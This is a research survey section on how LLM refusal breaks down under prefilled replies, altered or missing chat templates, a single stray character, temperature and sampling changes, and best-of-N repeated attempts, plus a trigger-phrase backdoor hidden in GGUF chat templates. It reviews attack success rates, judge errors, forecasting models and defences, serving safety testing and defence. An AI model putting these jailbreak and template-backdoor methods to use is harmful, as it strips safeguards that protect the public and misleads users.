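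The automated judges are a larger source of uncertainty, mainly where the rates are low. With a prefill in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage, GPT-OSS-Safeguard marked a reply as successful for 40% of requests, and Qwen3Guard did so for 84%. Both marked the same reply as successful for only 25%. A reader could reasonably conclude from these numbers that the model resists either well or badly.

Random errors by Qwen3Guard don't explain the gap. With no prefill, it flagged at least one reply for 46.4% of requests in the best group of five attempts and for 46.9% across all 115. Random flagging of harmless replies would have made the rate across all 115 much higher. Qwen3Guard seems instead to have consistently flagged the replies to certain requests, perhaps because the model's reasoning discussed the harmful subject before refusing. The high rates are more reliable, since each judge separately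 gave GPT-OSS-120B an any-attempt rate of 100% when the reasoning stage was bypassed and the final answer was prefilled.

Automated judges can also miss harmful replies. Vega and colleagues' judge gave a figure of 66%, compared with 91% from human rating, because it tended to rate replies as harmless if they contained an apology or a warning alongside harmful content. Only one researcher did the human rating, so the 91% is also uncertain. Struppek and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which they don't think affect the overall pattern.

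Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That is plausible for models that kept their reasoning stage, but less certain for GPT-OSS without its reasoning stage, because it became less accurate at mathematics. Vega and colleagues noticed that some of the replies they counted as successful were very general or possibly wrong, though they used much weaker models.

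Most of the requests also asked only for general information that takes little reasoning to provide, and none resembled the specialised technical questions involved in an actual attempt to make a weapon. The researchers expect prefills to work on such questions too, but they didn't test this, and a model might comply but still give a poor answer. The study is strong evidence that refusal fails after a prefill, but much weaker evidence about how much real capability an attacker gains.

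### Other surveys from 2026

Newer models refuse direct requests more reliably but remain vulnerable to prefills. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a prefill, the highest rate they obtained was 99.4%. They used the same short text for every request, so the result doesn't depend on writing a new opening each time.

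*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested three reasoning models through their developers' own services, using 100 AdvBench requests. Each request got one reply per condition, so repeated attempts did not raise the rates. Depending on the prefilled answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only open-weight model of the three, gave harmful replies to between 19% and 76% of requests, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to between 78% and 99%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never went above 1%.

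Brůna and colleagues also inserted harmful reasoning without a prefilled answer, and the success rate stayed at 0% or 1% in all three models. The same reasoning made a prefilled answer considerably more effective in the DeepSeek and Google models. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning rarely worked alone because it ended at a natural break, where a model can continue in many ways, including with a refusal. This is compatible with the FAR.AI results, because there the harmful text often appeared in the reasoning itself and the final answer was still a refusal, whereas Brůna and colleagues supplied complete reasoning and scored only what came after it.

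At least one recent open-weight model sometimes returns to refusing after it has begun to help. With one of the prefills, 22% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's replies began to help and then turned to refusal before finishing, more than the 19% that counted as full successes. The most effective prefills nearly eliminated these reversals and produced full answers instead.

DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the replies, including its own. Human ratings of 100 replies matched its ratings in 92% of cases, but those replies came from only one model and one condition.

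Brůna and colleagues conclude from the low rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 that the weakness can be fixed. They suggest that the model may notice text it did not write, but the evidence for this is thin. When Wang and colleagues explained prefills to several models and asked whether earlier replies were their own, only GPT-5.2 did consistently better than chance across different wordings of the question on two sets of test conversations. Customers also cannot turn off the safeguards on Anthropic's service, while Google's filters for Gemini 3 are off by default, so the test can't separate what the models learnt in training from what the services add. Only what the models learnt in training would carry over to a downloaded model.

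In another test, Kien Do of the security group TrendAI Research tried prefill attacks on 11 models from four providers. The attacks succeeded on open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and on the closed models Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Kien Do attributes the weakness to safety training in general, not to the release of weights. On this view, closed models are safer from these attacks mainly when their provider's service blocks prefilling.

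Some large audits test models that have been altered, so they don't measure how the original parameters respond to a prefill. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes tests with FAR.AI in which the researchers tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21.

### What developers and official evaluators report

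The prefill results for GPT-OSS and the Kimi models come from FAR.AI, not from OpenAI or Moonshot AI. None of the surveys described here covers two other recent open-weight releases, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Developers can test for this weakness themselves. According to Brůna and colleagues, Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefills among the things it evaluates, though in documents about closed models.

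Government evaluators have examined the safeguards of some open-weight models, and their findings mostly concern cyberattacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released and described its safeguards as mixed. Among other things, it found that the safeguards allow the model to help an automated agent develop software exploits.

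Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without pushback, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These findings cannot replace a prefill test. If a model already helps when asked, a prefill has no refusal to overcome. The test matters most on subjects where the model refuses, because a low compliance rate on direct requests can make it look safer than it is. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.3% would look excellent in an assessment that used only direct requests.

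### Whether hosted services still accept prefills

Several large providers have withdrawn prefill, but not on every model or interface. Anthropic promoted the feature in 2025 but began to remove it with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched on February 5, 2026, without prefill support (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The restriction now also applies to the company's small, fast models. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefills when Brůna and colleagues tested it, but in October 2026 Anthropic warned developers that prefills can cause an error on its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5.

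Brůna and colleagues checked whether other services accepted prefills at the time of their tests. OpenAI's two main interfaces ignored a supplied opening and started a fresh reply. Google's native interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepted prefills, but a second interface to the same models still did, which made their Gemini experiments possible. DeepSeek accepted prefills and also let customers supply the model's reasoning. The researchers reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026.

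Do's successful attack on GPT-4o seems to conflict with the finding about OpenAI, but the tests ran through TrendAI's own infrastructure and may have reached the model through an interface where OpenAI does not enforce its policy.

Each host of an open-weight model has to decide separately whether to accept prefilled replies. According to Do, common server programs for running these models do not check by default who wrote the last message in a conversation, and leave that check to the administrator. A company that offers an open-weight model to customers can add it.

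## Experiments that change the conversation format

A user can weaken refusal by changing the conversation format, without writing any of the reply. If safety training always used the same template markers, the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests only in that format. Text without the markers also looks more like pretraining text, where an assistant's refusal seldom follows a question. In the experiments on internal signals, much of the safety decision occurred at the template's tokens, which also suggests that refusal depends on the format.

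It matters who changes the format. A user may do it deliberately to get a harmful reply, and a developer may do it by mistake. A third party may also alter a model's template before passing the model on, in which case the user is the victim.

### Removing or replacing the markers

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically study deliberate changes to the chat template. They tested two kinds of change on eight models, using 520 AdvBench requests. In a format mismatch, the user removes the template's markers or substitutes another model's. In a message overflow, the user's text continues into the assistant's turn, which amounts to a prefill. They could test format mismatch on only five of the models because the services for Gemini and the two Claude models didn't let users change the format.

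The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a reply that Llama Guard 2, a trained classifier, rated harmful. ChatML is a template from OpenAI.

| Model | Normal template | No markers | ChatML | Most successful prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 95.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 94.1 |
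| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | not tested | 66.0 |

Removing the markers raised the rate of harmful replies on all five models. Substituting ChatML had little effect on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies with ChatML than with its own template. Refusal in these models therefore doesn't depend on one exact set of markers, and the text may only need to look like a conversation with an assistant. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are exceptions. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies as often with Vicuna's simple template (77.7%) as with no markers.

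Jiang and colleagues also measured the probability of particular harmful replies. Over 50 requests, removing the markers raised the probability of the opening tokens by an average factor of ten billion. The exact wording could still be very rare, as it would be after a rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁵, so the rates in the table are better evidence.

### One stray character

A much smaller change can have a similar effect. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added one common character to the formatted input of eight open models and gave them 100 AdvBench requests. The rate of replies without a refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna, from 36% to 100% for Guanaco, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% for Mistral. It rose by only 11 percentage points for Falcon and 6 for MPT, went from 0% to 3% for Llama 3, and stayed at 0% for Llama 2.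 The researchers detected refusals only by matching phrases, but when they read 80 of the replies, they agreed with the automatic label on 74.

The explanation lies in how models divide text into tokens. Tokenizers usually merge the character with the text after it, so it is seldom a token of its own. When Lin and colleagues ran the models' tokenizers on 10,000 samples of web text, the standalone token most often came before a number. A model given this token at the start of a reply may therefore begin a numbered list instead of refusing. Consistent with this, none of the models normally opened with a number, but many did once the character was present.

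Llama 2 normally starts every reply with that same character, so its training had already covered what should follow. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions. For one copy, every example reply began with the character. That copy's rate was 23%, compared with 99% for the other. Other punctuation marks still worked against it, so what it learned applied to that one character and not to small format changes in general.

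### Results on newer models

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three later models, each with and without its template. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own trained judge.

| Model | Own template | Some markers removed | No template |
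|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 33.9 |

Refusal still depends on the format, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. On *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, removing the template raised the rates by only 4 to 9 points. The test in the middle column is the closest to the single-character study. Its results suggest that minor faults in the format still matter, at least for Qwen2.5, though removing markers isn't the same as adding a character.

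In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model. Removing the template raised the rate of harmful replies from 7% to 35% on StrongREJECT requests that other attacks had rewritten. On two other sets of requests, the rate rose by 5 and 9 percentage points.

At least one newer model stops working properly without its chat template, which makes it hard to interpret comparisons of replies with and without the template. *ASCII Attack* (2026) made this comparison on Google's Gemma 4 31B, using the same prompts in both conditions. Without the template, 76.9% of replies to the attack prompts were degenerate, nearly all of them stuck repeating the same text, compared with 0.3% with the template. Of the 115 replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful in the condition without a template, 94 were degenerate. Matching refusal phrases gave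 an apparent effect of 52.5 points, three to six times what any of the judge models found, because the repetitive replies didn't contain those phrases and so weren't counted as refusals.

This casts some doubt on the older figures too. In *ChatBug*, Vicuna's rate without markers was 90.6% when scored by phrase matching but 40.4% when scored by Llama Guard 2, and even a trained classifier can misclassify repetitive text as harmful. The rise for Llama 3 is probably too large to come entirely from such errors, but future tests should remove degenerate replies before scoring.

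### What format changes add to the prefill results

When only the format changes, the model has to write the opening of its reply itself. A harmful reply then shows that even refusal at the first token, where shallow alignment leaves safety training strongest, depends on context. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening might therefore not fix this weakness if all the training examples use the normal template.

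Format changes add less for someone who already controls the transcript. On all four open models in *ChatBug*, the best prefill produced more harmful replies than removing the markers did. But format changes can strengthen other attacks. One method of rewriting requests drew harmful replies from Llama 2 7.3% of the time on its own, and 83.3% of the time when Jiang and colleagues also removed the markers.

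### Mistakes by developers

Lin and colleagues discovered the single-character effect through an error in another experiment, and they warn that an engineer could easily add a stray character without noticing. Poor documentation made such errors more likely. Of the eight models they studied, only four had papers that described the template, and only five came with a template file.

Software for running models can also introduce faults. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. Each bug lowered the quality of the model's replies without triggering an error message. About a quarter belonged to a category that includes misconfigured chat templates and mistakes in the code that defines the model. The study didn't measure refusal, so it shows that such faults occur in practice but not how often they make a model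 less safe.

Gemma 4 31B was the only one of the eleven models in *ASCII Attack* whose file contained no working template, so the serving program, Ollama, supplied one. Two laboratories running identical weights in different software could therefore get different refusal rates. The two versions of Ollama used in the study formatted prompts identically, but *ASCII Attack* still recommends recording the program and its version with every result.

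A developer who gets the conversation format wrong by mistake usually wants the model to refuse and can correct the format once someone finds the error. It is therefore worth testing refusal on the finished service, because a good result from the model's original developer may not hold in a different setup.

### Altered templates in downloaded models

Many people run compact copies of open-weight models that third parties have prepared and uploaded. These copies often come as GGUF files, which hold both the weights and the chat template. The template is a small program that runs on every request, and whoever repackages the model can edit it without changing the weights.

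Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested maliciously altered chat templates. The templates behaved normally until a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, then added hidden instructions to the model's input. Across 18 models from seven families, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared. Without it, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

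The models gave wrong answers because they followed instructions that appeared to come from the operator. This can harm a user who asks an ordinary question, even if refusal works as intended. Better refusal of harmful requests wouldn't necessarily help, since an instruction to get a fact slightly wrong doesn't look like a request for a weapon.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with an altered template to Hugging Face, and its automated security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but the altered template was plain text that used only standard features. A clean scan or a high download count is therefore weak evidence that a template is genuine, and checking that the weights match the original would not reveal the change.

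A better check is to extract the template before running the model and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Organisations often have good reasons to customise a template, so a difference doesn't prove tampering, but someone should read the added lines to see what they do. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the findings were published.

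### Training on varied formats

If refusal depends on the format because training used only one, the problem may be fixed by training on several. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on examples without the template's markers and examples with prefilled replies. After 20 passes through the data, the attack success rate without markers fell from 40.4% to 0%, and the rates for two kinds of prefill fell from about 89% to 1.9% and 6.4%. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness in conversation, dropped from 6.28 to 6.02.

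Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss, but the loss is hard to attribute to training on varied formats in particular. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the score to 6.07 and protected the model much less. The test also used the same types of attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist an unfamiliar format.

Liu and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that safety training makes refusal depend on the chat template. They started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that resisted about 35% of the rewritten StrongREJECT requests, with or without its template. After supervised safety training, it resisted 99% with the template and 78% without. About two-thirds of the improvement carried over to unformatted text, and the rest depended on the template. In a reinforcement learning run, the gap between results with and without the template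 grew during roughly the first 40 steps and then narrowed, which suggests that the model learned the link between template and refusal early.

Their remedy runs each training example through the model twice. The second time, the model cannot attend to the template's tokens and is trained to give the same safe reply. Together with harmless examples that contain alarming words, this cut the average gap across three sets of requests from 12.8 to 3.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the gap fell from 13.5 to 5.4 points.

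A smaller gap doesn't always mean more refusal without the template. In the 7-billion-parameter model, resistance without the template rose from 78% to 96% on StrongREJECT but fell slightly on the other two sets, where the gap shrank because the model had become less safe with the template. When the template was missing, a version trained without the harmless examples did better on all three sets than the model with ordinary safety training, but it refused harmless requests about as often.

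Training on ordinary data in varied formats does not replace training on refusals in varied formats. Budathoki and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, which often weakened refusal. Gemma 2's rate of complying with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when all the training examples used the chat template, to 38.9% when half were in plain text, and to 19.2% when all were in plain text.

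It is still unclear how well training on some formats protects against others. Llama 3 kept refusing under another model's template, which suggests that refusal can carry over between formats that resemble a conversation. But training Vicuna on a single character didn't protect it against other punctuation. A more demanding test would be to train a model to refuse in several templates and in plain text, then measure refusal in formats it had never seen, because a local user can always invent a new format.

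## Experiments with decoding settings and repeated sampling

A local user can get a different answer without changing the request, the format or the opening of the reply, either by adjusting how the software picks tokens or by asking again. An aligned model usually gives refusal a high probability, but less than 1. Decoding settings change how often less likely replies appear, and each new attempt is another chance to get one.

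### How the settings work

The software divides the model's raw score for each token, z, by a number called the temperature, T, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones spread them apart. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with a 99% chance of refusal and a 1% chance of compliance. The chance of compliance rises to about 9% at T = 2 and falls to about 0.01% at T = 0.5.

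A high temperature also damages the rest of the text. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. At T = 2, the right token's probability drops below 1%, so the reply becomes nonsense.

To avoid this, the software usually discards unlikely tokens before picking the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches p, so the number it keeps varies by position. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97%, any p below 0.97 leaves no alternative, and every reply starts with that token however many times the user asks. Top-k with k above 1 always leaves an alternative, though the software may rarely pick it.

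### Refusal under different settings

According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that varying the decoding settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful replies sampled from aligned open models.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They took the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at three temperatures. At the highest temperature, an average of 91.9% of replies were coherent refusals. But 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, received at least one coherent reply in ten that was not a refusal.

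Those figures measure how stable refusal is, not how much harm results. About half of the test requests were ones a model should answer, and a model that refuses one of these under greedy decoding but answers it at a high temperature does no harm.

At the highest temperature, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to requests it normally refused departed from its usual wording within the first four tokens. About half of these no longer matched a known refusal opening, and the others refused in different words. Howard and colleagues' defence first generates the start of the greedy reply and returns that reply if it is a refusal. This raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, but someone running the model locally can leave out the check.

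*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, sampling five replies at each of four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, the verdict varied among refusal, partial help and full compliance across the 20 replies. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the replies became less coherent, so more randomness does not always lead to more harmful help. Most requests for copyrighted text got unstable verdicts, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did, so part of the instability reflects uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

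Temperature seems to affect refusal more than top-p or top-k, at least in the two safety-trained reasoning models that *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examined. Looser top-p and top-k settings also weakened refusal in those models.

### Many attempts at many requests

Let p now stand for the probability that one attempt produces a harmful reply. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, as in the earlier formula. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, p has to be below about 0.01%.

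The formula applies to one request, while a benchmark reports an average over many. Suppose half the requests have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per request produce at least one success on only 43% of the requests. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average. In the last row, p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5, so many requests have a very small p but none has p = 0.

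| Spread of p across requests | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2% for half, 0 for half | 1.0% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Smooth spread | 1.0% | 8.8% | 42.6% | 78.3% | 93.0% |

The last two cases look almost the same at 100 attempts. After 10,000, no attempt has succeeded for half of the requests in one case, but for only 7% in the other. A tester can't determine which case applies from an average success rate, even one measured over 100 attempts.

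In Howard and colleagues' experiment, about 8% of single replies at the highest temperature were no longer coherent refusals. If every request had carried the same 8% risk, ten draws would have produced at least one such reply for about 57% of requests, but the highest figure for any model was 38%. Part of this gap exists because the 8% includes garbled replies and the 38% does not. The rest suggests that the failures were concentrated on certain requests.

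### Redrawing the reply and rewording the request

For each attempt, a user can either redraw, sending exactly the same request and letting chance produce a different reply, or reword the request. Studies of "best-of-N" attacks, in which the attacker makes N attempts and keeps a successful one, often combine the two.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures the effect of repeated sampling alone. The study drew 10,000 replies to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests without changing the wording or settings. With a single greedy reply per request, every model but the smallest gave harmful replies to fewer than 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 draws, the number of requests with at least one harmful reply was 6 to 60 times higher. The ranking of models also changed with the number of draws. One Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 draws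 per request.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known rewording attack, which makes random surface changes to the text before each attempt. With 10,000 attempts, it succeeded on about half or more of 159 requests for every model tested. On three closed models, 500 reworded attempts had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as 500 attempts with the unchanged requests. When the researchers sampled new replies to the wordings that had worked, only about 30% were harmful.

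An invented example shows why rewording can help so much. Suppose that one wording in 20 gives a 20% chance of a harmful reply and the other 19 give none, so the average is 1%. Trying 100 different wordings once each produces at least one harmful reply 63% of the time. Trying ten wordings ten times each does so 37% of the time. Trying one random wording 100 times does so only 5% of the time, because it is usually a wording that never works. All three methods use 100 attempts, so a success rate "at 100 attempts" means little unless the report also states what changed between attempts.

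Repeated sampling can also make an attack's method seem more effective than it is. Some attacks revise a prompt step by step, and each step gives the model another chance to comply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compared the revised prompts with the first one and found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved the prompt. To account for the effect of repetition, Struppek and colleagues gave models 115 attempts without a prefill as a baseline.

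### Predicting the risk at large N

Making thousands of attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict the success rate from fewer attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern behind many of these predictions. For any one request, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, the share of requests with no successful attempt can shrink much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

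Schaeffer and colleagues prove that when the spread of p follows a power law close to zero, this share shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵇ. The smooth spread in the table is an example with b = 0.5, so at large N each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining share by about 3.2.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the beta distribution that best explains the counts. This is a beta-binomial model, because it combines a beta distribution for p with a binomial distribution for the number of successes. If S(n) is the success rate after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is:

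S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)ᵅ

α describes how many requests have a p close to zero. For example, if the model has complied at least once with 60% of requests after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 87%.

A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, but it is unreliable when successes are rare. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The method would then estimate a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

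Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, their method's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random rewording did worse than a specially trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

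In September 2026, Biroli disputed the fixed power law in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli's model comes from the physics of particles escaping from traps, and gives the chance of a harmful reply as:

p = exp(−α − η/T)

In this formula, α is the request's own barrier (not the α in Feng and colleagues' forecast), η is an extra barrier that varies with each rewording, and T is the temperature. Across requests, α follows a bell curve. This makes very hard requests rarer than a power law implies, so the exponent b rises as N grows. In tests with 400 AdvBench requests, b rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

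Biroli fitted the statistical model to 100 rewordings per request and forecast the results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the forecasts of the share of requests still refused were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. A fixed exponent estimated from the first hundred attempts can therefore make a language model look safer at 10,000 attempts than it is.

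The trap model also predicts a smaller effect of temperature, because temperature affects only the η part of the barrier. If p is 1% at T = 1, the model with α = 2 predicts that p will be 3.7% at T = 2, whereas p would be 10% if temperature affected the whole barrier. On Biroli's data, the trap model predicted the effect of temperature several times more accurately than assuming that temperature affects the whole barrier.

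Halder and colleagues found that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large N. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request alone, and the curve for any single request falls exponentially.

The evidence for the trap model is still narrow. It comes from language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the words. Both forecasting methods assume that every request has some chance of success. If 10,000 independent attempts at a request all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

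### Attempts that are not really different

All these calculations require attempts that can turn out differently. In July 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported in *Depth, Not Breadth* that part of their experiment had not met this requirement. They had sent an identical prompt 100 times under greedy decoding and counted each reply as a separate attempt, but the replies differed only through tiny numerical variations in the software, so they were in effect a single attempt.

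They repeated the experiment with random sampling and recommend checking the ratio of distinct replies to draws. After the correction, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same message each time.

Their results also show that the average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how well a defence withstands repeated attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, a defence that asks the model to assess the request before answering stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the first defence failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The classifier would have failed on about 99 if its failures had been spread evenly, so it evidently failed often on a few requests and almost never on the rest.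 The model's self-assessment, by contrast, was randomly sampled and could change between attempts at the same request.

### When judges make mistakes

Over many attempts, a judge's false alarms accumulate along with real successes, and can far outnumber them when harmful replies are rare. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful replies but also one harmless reply in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10%, but the chance of at least one flag is about 66%. Only about 8% of flagged replies would be harmful. The study of tail risks is especially exposed to such errors because it samples 10,000 replies per request.

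In Biroli's audit, a human reader checked replies from Qwen2.5-3B and agreed with 14% of the harmful verdicts from one judge, Granite Guardian, and 79% of those from another, the HarmBench classifier. When both judges flagged a reply, the reader agreed 88% of the time. The trap model's forecasts worked with either judge, but Biroli warns that its fitted risk levels are not rates of harm as a person would judge it.

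The problem probably gets worse during attacks, because judges are less reliable on unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack can exploit this by generating candidates until the judge makes a mistake. Hughes and colleagues read every reply their judge flagged and removed the false positives. This could understate the success rate, because the attack sometimes stopped at a false positive and never made its remaining attempts.

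Judging the same reply several times removes some of the noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when ten verdicts all had to agree, though they used a very small set of prompts. This rule also discards real successes, because a judge that flags a harmful reply 95% of the time, independently on each reading, will flag it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

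### Whether a harmful reply exists

Repeated sampling shows how likely a harmful reply is. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) poses a different problem, which it calls the jailbreak oracle problem: given a model, a request, decoding settings and a judge, determine whether any harmful reply has a probability above a chosen threshold. Such a reply can exist even if ordinary sampling would almost never find it.

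The threshold has to take length into account, because any particular long reply is extremely unlikely. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a given 200-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Lin, Suri and colleagues therefore compare a reply's probability with that of typical replies of the same length. Their main threshold is one ten-thousandth of the typical probability. They equate this with a jailbreak that appears about once in 10,000 generations, but the threshold compares individual texts, so it doesn't give the overall chance of a harmful reply.

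Their program, BOA, first samples ten replies in the usual way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations, giving less likely opening tokens a better chance than normal sampling would and using a judge's scores to choose which branches to follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, BOA found harmful replies to 24.2% of 128 requests, while ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens found them for 11.7%. On Llama 2, the figures were 7.0% and 3.9%.

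On Llama-3.1-8B, the search succeeded on more than 90% of requests under every top-k setting tested, compared with 24.2% under the model's default top-p setting. Top-k keeps unlikely tokens available and the search specifically selects them, so someone who only switches to top-k should not be expected to get harmful replies 90% of the time.

Huang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that safety training may be too closely fitted to default decoding settings. BOA's results are consistent with this, since for 30 of the 128 requests the search failed under Llama's default settings but succeeded under the alternatives. But some of the alternatives also left more tokens to choose from, which could explain the result on its own.

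When BOA finds a harmful reply, it shows that one exists, as long as the judge is right. A failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists, because between 41% and 70% of searches, depending on the model, ran out of time after ten minutes.

For a company that fixes the decoding settings, the likelihood of a harmful reply is the more useful measure, because it shows how many harmful replies to expect from a given number of requests. On a local machine, the user can choose tokens directly instead of sampling them. If the first token of a compliant reply has a probability of one in a billion, repeated sampling is very unlikely to produce it, but the user can select it in a single step. Prefill sets several tokens at once, so only the model's behaviour after the opening matters.

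Without top-k or top-p, every token has a probability above zero, so any text exists among a model's possible outputs, and a user can produce it by selecting every token. A user who did that would learn nothing from the model. It is more useful to ask how much the user must supply, or how long a search must run, before the model adds harmful information that the user did not already have. The user must also recognise a correct answer among the candidates, which may be difficult without expert knowledge.

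Training can make such replies much harder to find. Lin, Suri and colleagues also tested a model with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe even when its hidden states are disturbed. BOA found no harmful replies under that model's default settings, and found them for only 2.3% of requests under top-k. Recovery training might also help against repeated sampling, because a sampled reply that opens with compliance could still turn back to refusal.

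## Training experiments that extend refusal deeper into a reply

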